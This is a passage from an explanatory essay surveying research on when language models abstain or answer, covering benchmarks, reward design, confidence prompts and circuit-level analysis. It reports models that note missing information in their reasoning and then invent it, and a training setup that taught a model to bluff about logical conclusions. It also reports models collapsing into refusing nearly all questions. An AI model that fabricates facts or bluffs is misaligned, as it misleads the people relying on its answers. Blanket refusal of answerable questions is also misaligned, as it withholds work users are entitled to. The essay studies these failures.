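Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) later found contrary evidence in *AbstentionBench*, when they tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On most kinds of unanswerable question, the model abstained correctly more often after the preference stage. The next stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify as correct, made it abstain less often. However, these questions had no definite answer, and raters may accept an abstention more readily on them than on questions they expect an assistant to be able to answer.

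A developer can also replace raters' preferences with a written rule. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) did this for 100 legal questions, each paired with six versions of the retrieved documents. If the documents contained the answer, the rule ranked any attempt above an abstention, and ranked attempts by faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness. If the documents didn't contain the answer, it ranked an abstention above every attempt. This produced 1,220 training pairs. The rule works only if someone knows which documents contain the answer, but a law firm's own experts could often identify them.

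### Reasoning can make abstention worse

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they might detect when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this and other aspects of abstention with 20 models and 20 datasets. The datasets cover false premises, missing details, subjective matters and several other reasons not to give a definite answer. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose of prednisone in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. A language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

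Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Performance across datasets ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost no correct abstentions on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced correct abstentions by 24% on average. Correct abstentions fell even on maths and science questions, where the training had made the models more accurate. When the researchers gave one of the models more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer.

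This fits the argument about scoring, since such training rewards a correct final answer but not recognising that there isn't one. But the two reasoning models date from early 2025, and the effect isn't inevitable. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. In the study, a system prompt describing when to abstain also helped both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them abstain much more often on answerable questions.

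### Telling a model what mistakes cost

A confidence target works only if models respond to it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this scoring rule on ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models hardly changed how often they abstained and kept answering nearly everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of them were usually wrong. Explicitly telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made no real difference.

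Software can apply the rule by asking the model how confident it is and withholding the answer if its confidence is below the target. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of at least 10, this improved every model's average score. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores were still below zero, so the models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The rule can't work well when a model reports high confidence in wrong answers.

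Models use some internal estimate of confidence when they decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the difficulty of the question. But the stated penalty for an error does not seem to affect how confident a model must be before it answers.

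Models can also be poor at choosing which questions to skip. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o first had to answer SimpleQA questions and was later allowed to abstain. It abstained on 85% of the questions it had answered incorrectly, but also on 65% of those it had answered correctly. Because 64% of its original answers were correct, abstaining removed about 31 wrong answers and 41 correct ones per 100 questions.

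### Offering a reward for abstaining

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a prompt that asks the model for its confidence, announces a reward for abstaining and a penalty for errors, and adds five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure.

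The table shows how GPT-5 mini did on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure people and things.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when unsure | 29% | 22% |
| All three elements | 56% | 36% |
| Without the announced payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 26% |
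| Without the principles | 68% | 42% |

The researchers made the model guess after each abstention to find out what it had withheld. With the full prompt, it had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. That is much better than abstaining at random, but more than a third of the answers it gave were still wrong. If it had answered only when it really had at least a 70% chance of being right, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong.

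The simple instruction to say "I don't know" had unpredictable effects. It made GPT-5 mini very cautious, and a small Llama model abstained on 99.8% of the questions. The full prompt worked more consistently, separating right answers from wrong ones better than the two simpler versions in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-5 mini, though, software that ranked the answers by stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage, with 32% of the given answers wrong.

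Zong and colleagues then tried extreme payoffs. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%, while raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. The first result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that penalties do little. But the model wasn't maximizing its score. With 40 points for abstaining and at most 1 for answering, it should never have answered, yet it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The payoffs seem to work more like a hint about how cautious to be. Operators can use such a hint, but they have to measure its effect and can't assume that stating a 90% target will make 90% of answers right.

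### Training with a reward for "I don't know"

Developers can also train models with rewards that favor abstaining over answering wrongly. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this amounts to a confidence target of 50%, and proposes a reward that depends on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed. Abstaining earns 1 point if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The model thus learns to abstain on hard questions while still answering easy ones.

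*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a more generous reward, which gives 1 point for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model could get a perfect score by always admitting uncertainty. But an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the model kept the answers it was confident about because that was the smallest change in behaviour that would raise its reward.

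Researchers disagree about how finely a developer can control the result. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, and that moderate rewards worked best. But when Zhang and colleagues varied the same reward in TruthRL, coverage hardly changed.

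Too high a reward for saying "I don't know" can also make a model give up almost entirely. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model that could solve about 70% of a set of school maths problems. Their theory predicts that this can happen when "I don't know" earns more than the model's average reward for attempting an answer, here about 0.7 points if a correct answer earns 1. No run collapsed (answered at most a fifth of the problems) when the reward for abstaining was below that level, but every run did when it was far enough above. The model could have kept answering the easy problems, but training on one problem also changes how it responds to others.

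In high-stakes use, a developer might want abstaining to earn a reward of 0.9 so that the model answers only when it is 90% sure. But a model that is right 70% of the time might learn to stop answering before it learns to tell easy questions from hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest favouring attempts until the model gets better at them, then making them less rewarding. On a logic task, this order kept the desired behaviour in at least 67% of cases, compared with at most 47% when the final rewards applied from the start. They haven't shown that this approach works for factual questions.

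### Where the decision goes wrong inside the model

In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, some rewards taught the model to bluff by claiming that a conclusion followed from the given rules when it didn't. A linear probe that they had fitted before this training could still detect from the model's internal activity whether the conclusion followed. A model that has learned to guess may therefore still contain the information that a detector needs.

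In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that turn such information into a decision. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on both answerable and unanswerable questions. For the first token of each reply, they subtracted the model's highest score for a token that would begin an abstention from its highest score for any other token. They took a positive result to mean that the model was about to answer, and this matched what it did 97.6% of the time.

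They then found which components affected this difference by learning how far to turn each one up or down. Typically, about 5% had a clear effect. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. The models answered about 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal scores contained evidence that many of these had no answer.

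Moderately strengthening the abstaining components reduced the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from about 30% to 20%, but increased the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 42%. Moving a detector's threshold involves the same trade-off. A small classifier that used each component's contribution separately did better. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own first-token scores, and declined 13% of answerable questions instead of 32%. If half of the questions were unanswerable, as the published figures suggest, the classifier still answered about a quarter of those, and most of its gain came from answering more of the answerable ones.

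The study covers only questions that can't be answered from the available information. It doesn't test wrong answers to ordinary questions, such as an invented dissertation title, and a model may have no internal sign that such answers are wrong.

### Written rules and the fear of losing users

Developers' rules already favour admitting doubt. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, said that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification was better than confidently giving information that might be wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are. It also warns that an unhelpful response has drawbacks and is never automatically the safe choice. These principles are general, so a hospital that wants answers only above 90% confidence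 has to set that threshold itself.

In 2025 Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* that the remedy Kalai and colleagues proposed would drive away ChatGPT's users. Xing wrote that people who are used to confident answers would soon leave if the chatbot answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing added that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is worth paying for where mistakes are expensive but hard to justify for a consumer service that answers millions of questions a day.

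The 30% figure is doubtful. Xing based it on the paper's analysis of uncertain facts in training data. That analysis concerns facts with no pattern, such as obscure birthdays, but people ask about many other things. Better models also have less reason to abstain. Claude Fable 5.2 abstained on at most about one in ten of Artificial Analysis's difficult questions, though it would have to abstain more often to avoid most of its errors.

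Products can also set different confidence targets depending on how cautious they need to be. A consumer chatbot could use a low target and a hospital's assistant a high one, and tests with stated targets would reward a model that could do both. This is consistent with Xing's argument, since Xing accepts the cost of caution where errors are expensive.

Participants in Nahar's experiment disliked individual abstentions but hardly marked down the system as a whole, and they used it only once, so the experiment doesn't settle whether abstentions would drive users away. Companies that run large chatbots could find out by varying how often their assistants abstain and counting how many users return.
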